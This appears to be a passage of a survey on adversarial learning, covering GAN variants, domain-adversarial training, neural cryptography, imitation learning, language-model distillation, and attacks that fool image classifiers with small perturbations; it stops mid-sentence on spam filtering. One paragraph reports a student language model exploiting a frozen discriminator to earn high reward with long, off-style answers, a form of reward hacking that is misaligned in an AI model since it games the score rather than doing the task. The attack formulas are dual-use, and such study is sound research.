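Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, trained GANs to turn one kind of picture into another. Their system, pix2pix, learns from matching pairs, such as a drawing and a photograph of the same object. The generator starts from a picture, and the discriminator judges the result together with the original. At equilibrium the discriminator couldn't tell a translated picture from the true partner, so every output would be a plausible match for its input. Isola and colleagues write that such networks "also learn a loss function". They used the same architecture and objective for every problem and changed only the training data. Many internet users, including artists, later tried the software on their own pictures.

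Matching pairs are often unavailable. Nobody has, for example, photographs of the same scene with a horse and then with a zebra in the same pose. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, instead used separate collections of horse and zebra photographs. Their generator $G$ turns horses into zebras, and the discriminator compares the results with real photographs of zebras. The adversarial loss alone would let $G$ turn a horse in a field into any convincing zebra anywhere. To prevent this, they trained a second generator $F$ to translate in the other direction and added a penalty, called cycle consistency, whenever $F(G(x))$ differs from the original $x$.

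Cycle consistency stops $G$ from discarding details of the original, but more than one translation can satisfy it. Suppose half the pictures in each collection show a field and half a forest. If $G$ always swapped the two backgrounds and $F$ swapped them back, the zebra pictures would still have the right distribution and the cycle penalty would be zero. The published examples keep their backgrounds, presumably because it is easier for a network to leave most of a picture unchanged.

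### Features that hide their origin

A classifier often has to work on data that differ from its training data. It may be trained on synthetic images, which need no manual labelling, and then have to recognise real photographs. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, call the labelled training data the source domain and the data the classifier must work on the target domain. They assume that examples from the target domain are available but unlabelled.

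A domain-adversarial neural network has three parts. A feature extractor turns an input into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses the list to classify the input, and a domain classifier uses it to estimate which domain the input came from. The feature extractor corresponds to a GAN's generator and the domain classifier to its discriminator. At equilibrium, features from both domains would have the same distribution, and the domain classifier would do no better than chance. A feature extractor that produced the same list for every input would also make the distributions match, so the label predictor is needed to keep the features useful.

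The parts compete over

$$E = \text{label loss} - \lambda \cdot \text{domain loss},$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the domain matters. The feature extractor and the label predictor lower $E$, while the domain classifier raises it by lowering its own loss. One small addition, the gradient reversal layer, lets ordinary backpropagation do all of this at once. On the way forward the layer passes the features to the domain classifier unchanged, and on the way back it flips the sign of the gradient. The same update therefore improves the domain classifier and makes the features less useful to it.

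The layer first appeared in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), three months after the preprint on GANs. Ganin and colleagues describe GANs as a related idea that measures the discrepancy between two distributions in a very similar way. They derive their own method from a theorem that Ben-David and others published in 2006. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, the theorem is

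$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \text{divergence} + \beta.$$

An estimate of the divergence is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. The estimate is 2 when the classifier makes no errors and 0 when it does no better than chance. The last term, $\beta$, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier of the chosen kind can achieve on the two domains.

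Domain-adversarial training lowers the divergence, but it can leave $\beta$ large. Suppose 20% of the source emails and 80% of the target emails are spam. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a filter that uses them flags the same share of emails in both. A filter that is perfect on the source therefore flags 20% of the emails in each domain, so it misclassifies at least 60% of the target emails.

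On images, Ganin and colleagues reported large gains in accuracy (in percent):

| Training data → test data | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Trained on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → the same digits blended into photographs | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic numbers → house numbers in street photographs | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
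| Synthetic traffic signs → real ones | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

The method failed in the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, which vary much more. It also helped little with product reviews. In twelve tests, such as training on book reviews and then classifying reviews of kitchen appliances, it beat a plain network nine times, but its average gain across all twelve was only 0.2 percentage points.

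*Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) applies the technique to speech synthesis, where the reversed gradient is meant to keep a bias in the training data out of the features. One unusual recording can produce a very large gradient and destabilise training, so some researchers cap the gradient's size.

### An eavesdropper as the opponent

Domain-adversarial features hide a single fact about the input, whereas Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, tried to hide a whole message. They trained three networks named after the usual characters in cryptography. Alice turns a message and a secret key into a ciphertext. Bob is trained to recover the message from the ciphertext and the key, while Eve, the eavesdropper, is trained to recover it from the ciphertext alone.

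Alice and Bob together play the generator and Eve plays the discriminator, although Eve reconstructs messages instead of telling real data from fake. There is no data distribution to match. At equilibrium, Bob would recover every bit and Eve would do no better than guessing, which gets half the bits wrong. For messages of $N$ bits, Alice and Bob minimise

$$\text{Bob's error} + \frac{(N/2 - \text{Eve's error})^2}{(N/2)^2}.$$

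The second term is zero when Eve, the eavesdropper, gets exactly half the bits wrong. The target is not maximum error because an Eve that got every bit wrong could flip them all to recover the whole message. In training, Eve took two steps for each step by Alice and Bob, which gave Eve a slight advantage.

Abadi and Andersen ran the experiment 20 times with 16-bit messages and keys. Six runs failed outright. For the other fourteen, they froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch against them. Eve's error ranged from 4.67 to 6.97 bits and averaged 6.1, while random guessing would average 8. They counted a run as successful if Eve got at least 6 bits wrong and Bob almost none, a standard they call somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the 20 runs met it.

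So even the successful ciphers could leak information, although a perfect cipher was possible. When the key is random, the same length as the message and never reused, Alice can combine the two bit by bit with the XOR operation. This method is called the one-time pad, and an eavesdropper can do no better than guess, even with unlimited computing power. Abadi and Andersen gave the networks keys of the right length and a design that could learn this kind of mixing. In one successful run they examined, the networks had instead learned a cipher in which changing one bit of the key significantly altered three to six of the 16 numbers in the ciphertext.

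Cryptographers call a cipher secure only if every attacker within a stated limit on computing power fails to break it. The experiment gives no such guarantee because it tested only a handful of networks of one design. A larger network, or a person working by hand, might break a cipher that these networks could not. Eve could only listen, whereas real attackers may also alter messages or send their own. Abadi and Andersen acknowledge that their guarantees are much weaker than those of classical cryptography. The weakness showed in their public-key version, in which anyone can encrypt but only Bob should be able to decrypt. In most runs, a newly trained Eve read the messages nearly as well as Bob did. In one run the cipher withstood five new Eves, but Eve broke it after Alice and Bob had trained a little longer.

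Domain-adversarial features call for the same caution, since features that defeat one domain classifier may not defeat another. Ganin and colleagues checked this by training new classifiers on the finished features from the product reviews. These classifiers distinguished the domains less accurately than they did with an ordinary network's features, but they were linear, so this was a weak test.

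### Imitating an expert

In all the cases so far, the opponent's gradient flows directly into the learner. This is impossible when the learner's output passes through something whose gradient is unknown, such as a physics simulator. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a reward for each action. The program tries actions and makes those that earned a high reward more probable.

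*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) used a discriminator to supply the score for a program learning a task, such as walking, from recordings of an expert. The simplest approach to this problem, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as labelled data and trains a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. With this method, small errors add up, because a walker that leans slightly further than the expert ever did enters a situation missing from the recordings, where its next action is likely to be worse.

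In Ho and Ermon's method the policy, which is the network that chooses actions, plays the generator. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a situation $s$ and action $a$ came from the learner and not the expert. The method repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program records the resulting pairs of situations and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a step towards telling these pairs from the expert's.
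3. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step to lower the cost $\log D(s,a)$, with a limit on how far it may change at once.

If the learner produces a pair three times as often as the expert, the best discriminator gives it 0.75, and the cost is −0.29. A pair that the learner produces a third as often as the expert gets 0.25 and a lower cost of −1.39, so the policy shifts towards it. Because the pairs come from situations that the learner itself reaches, the discriminator also scores what happens after a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an equilibrium in which the learner and the expert would produce every pair equally often and the discriminator would always return 0.5. With few recordings, an exact match would be undesirable, because the learner could never do anything missing from them. A neural network discriminator relaxes this requirement by treating similar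 pairs alike.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, behavioural cloning never got beyond 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert with every number of recordings they tried. Behavioural cloning needed fewer recordings on one task, reaching for a target. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so the recordings were probably cleaner than human ones would be. The adversarial method removes the work of writing down a reward, but it needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn the tasks from the true costs.

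### Speeding up diffusion models

Researchers now often use adversarial losses to improve or compress models they first trained another way. Diffusion models are a natural candidate because they learn by regression. When the input is pure noise, the single guess with the lowest squared error is roughly an average of the training images, a blur much like the grey pixel. Generating the image in many small steps avoids the blur but takes time.

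A discriminator rejects blurred images, so it can train a model to generate sharp ones in a single step. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) continued training a pretrained diffusion model as the generator in a GAN, with real data for comparison. At equilibrium the generator would match the real data, whereas a model trained only to copy the slower diffusion model would inherit its errors. Their model generates two seconds of video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames per second in a single pass, in real time. It also generates still images in one step, with quality they describe as comparable to the best methods, so the gain there is in speed. To control the instability common in GAN training, they changed the architecture and added an approximate form of the $R_1$ penalty.

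### Distilling language models

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". When the teacher is a commercial language model, the student's developers usually see only the teacher's answers, not the probabilities behind them. The standard method is to fine-tune the student on these answers. This is behavioural cloning again, and as before, the student never learns from its own mistakes.

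*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the student model as the generator. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an added output that scores an answer to a given prompt. It learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, using a loss that depends on the difference between the two scores, as in the relativistic GAN. Because text is discrete, the student uses the discriminator's score as a reward. At equilibrium, the discriminator would be unable to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's.

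The teacher was GPT-5-Chat. To grade an answer, another model, GPT-4o, wrote a reference answer and scored both, and a result of 50 means that they were equally good. On held-out prompts from the same collection as the training prompts, the results were:

| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuning | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
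| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Ye and colleagues call their largest student comparable to the teacher, which scored 51.7. This claim deserves some scepticism because the student scored 50.0 before it had learned anything from the teacher, so the test barely separates the two models. The gain over fine-tuning is more convincing because all five students showed it on all four sets of prompts, but it was only 0.5 to 2.2 points. If the reference answer gets 9 marks out of 10, a gain of 1.5 points is about half a mark.

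One of their experiments shows why the opponent has to keep learning. They trained a discriminator, then froze it and used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator's flaws and producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far from the teacher's style. When the discriminator continued to learn, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

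Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SODA* that the discriminator is unnecessary. They collect the student's answers once, before any training, and pair each with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. After a brief fine-tuning stage, the student trains to make the teacher's answers more probable relative to its own old ones. They report that this matches or beats the leading methods in 15 of 16 comparisons while training ten times faster than adversarial distillation and using 27% less memory. This seems to contradict the failure of the frozen discriminator, since Chen and colleagues also use fixed data. Their student probably avoids that failure because it only compares given answers rather than searching for new ones that get a high score, so it has less opportunity to exploit a flawed score.

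Later work supports adversarial distillation but also shows how much its advantage varies. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, repeated it with two students and three different models as judges. Its average advantage over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge. They attribute part of the difficulty to a moving target. The best discriminator's score is, up to a constant for each prompt,

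$$\log \frac{\text{teacher's probability of the answer}}{\text{student's probability of the answer}},$$

so the reward changes whenever the student does. If the student briefly stops making some mistake, the discriminator gets no more examples of it and may forget to penalise it.

Their remedy fills half of each discriminator batch with answers the student gave in recent steps. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student currently does the reverse. The difference between the two rewards is $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. If the student had recently given each answer half the time, mixing in those older answers reduces the difference to about 2.01, so the student gets a gentler correction. However, once the student matches the teacher exactly, the rewards for A and B should be equal, but the older answers still leave a difference of about 0.77 in favour of A. The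 pool of old answers covers only about 16 steps, so this error should fade quickly.

With the remedy, average scores rose by a further 1.0 to 2.0 points. Ma and colleagues did not compare their method with *SODA*, so it is unclear whether the improved discriminator is worth the extra resources it needs.

### Self-play

In self-play, a program learns a game such as chess by playing against copies of itself. Chess and the original GAN are both zero-sum games, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Self-play and GAN training also both aim for a Nash equilibrium, which *Games of GANs* (Mohebbi Moghadam, Boroomand and colleagues, 2021) defines as a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

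Programs that learn to play games can cycle between strategies, much as a collapsing generator moves from one cluster of data to the next. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns the best reply to its latest opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If it instead learns the best reply to the whole history of past moves, the long-run frequency of each move approaches the equilibrium of one third. Ma and colleagues' pool of old answers relies on a similar idea.

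Rock-paper-scissors also helps explain why the order of minimisation and maximisation matters in a GAN. If each player must commit to one move, whoever chooses second always wins. Von Neumann proved that the order stops mattering in finite zero-sum games when players may choose at random. Mohebbi Moghadam and colleagues consider this the most crucial result about zero-sum games that applies to GANs. It is of limited use in practice, because training usually adjusts one generator and one discriminator, not a random mixture of many.

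Self-play is adversarial learning in the broad sense that it involves an opponent, but it does not use an adversarial loss. The rules of chess determine who won in the same way whether the opponent is a human or a program, so the opponent affects only how hard it is to win. In a GAN, by contrast, the generator has no score until the discriminator computes one. Equilibrium also means something different in chess, where it is a strategy that no opponent can exploit and there is no dataset to compare it with.

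In the neural cryptography experiment, Alice and Bob's loss depends directly on Eve's output, and its gradient reaches Alice through the Eve network. The experiment therefore uses a learned loss, unlike self-play in chess. Self-play's lack of a dataset would not be enough to exclude it, since Alice and Bob have no data distribution to match either.

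## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An attacker can use a classifier's gradient to alter an image, as with the spam filter. The altered image is an adversarial example if the classifier then gets it wrong. Formally, suppose a classifier $f$ gives an image $x$ its correct label $y$. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ for which $f(x + \delta) \neq y$, where $\delta$ comes from a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes. Researchers try to choose $\Delta$ so that a person would still give the altered image the label $y$, most often by limiting how much any one pixel may change.

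### Discovery in deep networks

By 2013, researchers had been finding ways past spam filters for almost ten years. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed how to fool deep networks that recognise images. Ian Goodfellow was a co-author, and the preprint on GANs followed six months later.

For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network return $l$:

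$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $r$, and the second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values valid. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label $l$, and adjusted the weight until the network returned $l$.

The method worked on every image the researchers tried, with small networks for handwritten digits and large ones for photographs. AlexNet, a well-known photo-recognition network, classified all the altered pictures they printed as ostriches. They had picked the examples at random, and the average distortion over 64 of them was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

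Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples that always fooled the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with its normal error rate of 2.1%. When they enlarged the changes to the images from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused 2.7% errors. Networks trained on different images therefore share the weakness, but fooling one network with examples made for another takes larger changes.

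They had no firm explanation, but suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to nearly every image, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number.

### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. They rejected the view that these examples lie in scattered pockets.

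Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, like the simple spam filter, and let an attacker change each input by at most $\epsilon$. A change $\eta$ moves the score by $w_1\eta_1 + \dots + w_n\eta_n$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and decreases every input that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$:

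$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(w).$$

If the average size of the weights is $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per input, the rise is $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 1.0$. An attacker who reverses the signs can lower a score of 0.5 to −0.5, and the probability from 0.62 to 0.38. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. The attacker's advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 inputs.

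For a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, because close to a given image one can approximate the loss $J$ by a straight line with those slopes. The same reasoning then gives

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one pass of backpropagation, whereas the 2013 search had to solve an optimisation problem for each image. A change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, made GoogLeNet, a large image network, misclassify a photograph.

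On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. A deep network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For a linear classifier, the method gives the worst possible change exactly. The error rate of one that only had to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

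The success of such a crude method supports the linear explanation. They also found that as an image moved steadily along the direction of $\eta$, the network's scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. This pattern would not appear if adversarial examples occurred only in scattered pockets.

Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because different networks trained on the same task may all resemble one linear classifier. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear and responds strongly only near particular patterns.

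Their tests also gave evidence against two other ideas. A group of twelve networks still got 91.1% of the altered digits wrong, though averaging several networks should help if each just had its own quirks. A generative model that could also classify digits got 97.5% wrong, though some researchers had hoped that such a model would resist because it learns what real data look like.

### Training on the worst case

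Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into a network's training data, but their method of finding those examples was too slow for wide use. The fast gradient sign method made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with equal weight on the loss for the original images and the loss for newly altered versions of them. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%, because most noise hardly affects the score.

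However, they had tested the network with the same attack they used to train it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that when $\epsilon$ is large, a network trained this way can overfit to the one-step attack and have no resistance to stronger ones. The 17.9% therefore probably overstates how robust the network was.

Mądry and colleagues instead started from what a robust classifier should achieve, and wrote it as

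$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the designer's, to find parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change. For CIFAR-10, they let each pixel change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels and repeated these steps:

1. The program moves each training image to a random point within the allowed range.
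2. It takes a step of 2 levels per pixel in the direction of the sign of the gradient, and brings any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the edge. It does this seven times.
3. It moves the classifier's parameters one small step to lower the loss on the altered images.

The attack in the first two steps is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it climbs the loss.

A low value of the objective would guarantee that no allowed change fools the classifier, at least on typical images. But for a deep network, PGD may not find the most damaging change. To see how likely it was to miss a worse one, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. The restarts are good evidence for this,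 but don't rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients don't lead to.

Updating the classifier also relies on an approximation. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

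"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a large CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, so testing only the one-step attack would have overestimated its robustness by about ten points. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an adversarially trained network classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack tested.

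### Comparison with GANs

GANs and adversarial training are both minimax games that involve a classifier. In a GAN, the classifier is the discriminator, which lowers its classification loss while the generator raises it. An attacker takes the generator's role in adversarial training. The main difference is that the designer usually wants to keep the generator from a GAN but the classifier from adversarial training.

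| | GAN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | $\min_G \max_D V(D,G)$ | $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$ |
| Minimising player and what it controls | Generator: its own parameters | Classifier: its own parameters $\theta$ |
| Maximising player and what it controls | Discriminator: its own parameters | Simulated attacker: a separate change $\delta$ to each image |
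| Kept after training | Usually the generator | The classifier |
| What an ideal solution guarantees | The generator reproduces the data distribution | If the remaining loss is near zero, no allowed change fools the classifier |

In adversarial training, the attacker solves a small new problem for each image, so a few steps of PGD can bring it close to the best attack before the classifier is updated. The discriminator in a GAN is a whole network, and it usually takes only one training step before the generator is updated. Adversarial training therefore follows the order of optimization in its min-max formula more closely than a GAN does, which may be one reason it cycles less.

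In a GAN, the objective's value at the ideal solution is known in advance ($-\log 4$), and reaching it means that the generator has succeeded. In adversarial training, the lowest achievable loss depends on the network and the data, and it may be high. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned the task well with ordinary training. Separating the classes with a margin around every image requires a more complicated boundary, and therefore a larger network.

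In the published version of the 2014 GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people "sometimes confused" GANs with adversarial examples. They explained that one finds an adversarial example by using gradients directly on a classifier's input, which does not train a generative model. They described adversarial examples mainly as a tool for analysing how neural networks behave.

They also wrote that, because of adversarial examples, GAN training "could be inefficient". If a classifier can confidently label an image as a cat when it has no visible feature of a cat, a generator might fool the discriminator with images that look nothing like the data. Training need not fail, because the discriminator keeps learning and can come to reject such images, but the generator's progress up to that point would be wasted. The gradient penalties that later stabilised GANs limit how sharply the discriminator's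 output responds to small changes, so they should reduce this problem too.

Researchers have since combined the two ideas, for example by training generators to produce adversarial examples and by using GANs to clean altered inputs.

### Why adversarial examples exist

In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed a rival account. One weakness of the linear argument is that high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable, because the scores of ordinary images can also grow with the number of inputs. A shift of 1.0 in the score changes the answer if typical scores are around 0.5, but not if they are around 50.

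*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and if the strict form of the linear explanation were correct, an image and its adversarial example would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict form, but a looser version could still be correct, because a line made of many short pieces can be almost straight.

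Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a different explanation, in which classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people can't see. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

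$$\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture has an average agreement with the label of 0.3, and an attacker can always shift it by 0.5. Its worst-case agreement is −0.2, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using this texture because such training does not distinguish robust features from brittle ones.

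To test whether brittle features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a class at random, and altered the image slightly so that a standard classifier put it in that class. They then labelled the image with the new class. To a person, the altered images look ordinary and their labels look random. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

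In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. The visible features now consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on normal images, so it must have learned something useful from changes that people can hardly see.

They also used an adversarially trained classifier to build a set of training images that kept mainly the features this classifier relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness. When they used a standard classifier to build the images instead, the network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

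These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are only accidents of a particular network, but they don't refute the linear explanation. A linear classifier's perturbation is the signs of its weights, scaled down, so a second linear classifier trained on the relabelled images would learn similar weights and do well on normal images. The two explanations largely address different questions. Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, and brittle features explain why a network is sensitive to those particular changes.

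Brittle features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

Researchers also disagree about what the brittle features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they count as features, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from real features alone.

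### Robustness today and its costs

Adversarial training remains the standard way to make a classifier robust, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). The usual test is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and a public leaderboard called RobustBench records the results. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier classifies correctly under attack. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all models without special protection had a robust accuracy below 10% under AutoAttack.

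Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 robust models from the leaderboard. The best one for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy (on unaltered images) of 93.6%. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. None of the CIFAR-10 models he covered was newer than 2024. The averages were much lower:

| Benchmark | Largest change per pixel | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
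|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares models with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture, and leaves out models for which Bunzel found no exact match. Only ten CIFAR-100 models remained, so the CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain. The ordinary models also came from other projects with their own training methods, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

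More recent work gives similar figures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested published ImageNet models on 1,000 photographs, and several scored between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compared small CIFAR-10 networks, and an established method reached 50.1% robust and 81.1% clean accuracy.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. The figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's, although it appears to be a new record, because the classifier is randomized and the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs. An attack that averages over more runs might lower the accuracy further.

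The loss of clean accuracy fits the theory of brittle features, because a robust classifier has to give up patterns that help on normal images. But the loss may not be inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although ordinary training doesn't find it.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, because every update requires an attack on the current classifier. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with a ten-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much computation. Training their best CIFAR-10 model took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and the model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three percentage points above the previous record.

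That model trained on 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. Earlier researchers had found that synthetic images improve adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much image quality matters by training classifiers on images from several generators, with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. Better images gave a lower loss for the same computation. They also made it worthwhile to devote a larger share of any extra computation to more images instead of a larger classifier. Generative models thus help defend classifiers, although the main generator in these experiments was a diffusion model, not a GAN.

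Their projections suggest that larger networks and more data won't solve the problem, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The compute estimate extrapolates far beyond any model they trained, so the exact figure is unreliable, and a better training method could change it.

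In a small study, people labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. In the rest, the attack had altered the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, even though no pixel had changed by more than 8 levels. On images this small, the usual limit of 8 levels therefore allows some attacks to change what the picture shows, and a classifier that agreed with people on every image would score only about 90%.

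## Did GANs give rise to the study of attacks on machine learning?

Ian Goodfellow helped write the paper that introduced adversarial examples in deep networks and, six months later, the one that introduced GANs. Both lines of work use the word "adversarial", and both grew quickly after 2014. A common account concludes that GANs came first and that research on attacks followed from them. As an argument, it has three premises:

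1. GANs made learning against an opponent popular.
2. Research on attacks against machine learning grew out of that popularity.
3. The categories of threat that researchers use, such as evasion and poisoning, came from the same source.

Researchers had been publishing on attacks for ten years before the first GAN, which counts against most of the claim that GANs gave rise to the field. But some of that earlier work resembles a GAN more closely than its date would suggest.

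### Spam filters and spammers

At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming used one machine-learning spam filter to defeat another. His program learned which words to add to a spam email to get it past the target filter.

Later that year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The spammer pays a cost for each change to an email and earns a fixed amount for each email that gets through. The filter is naive Bayes, which adds up a score for every word and blocks emails whose total is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Suppose an email is 3.0 above the threshold, and adding the words "syntax", "phoneme" and "corpus" would lower the total by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. If each added word costs 1 and a delivered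 email earns 20, the spammer adds all three.

The filter then gets to respond. For every email $x'$ that arrives, it works out which spam emails the spammer would have disguised as exactly this one, and adds up their probabilities:

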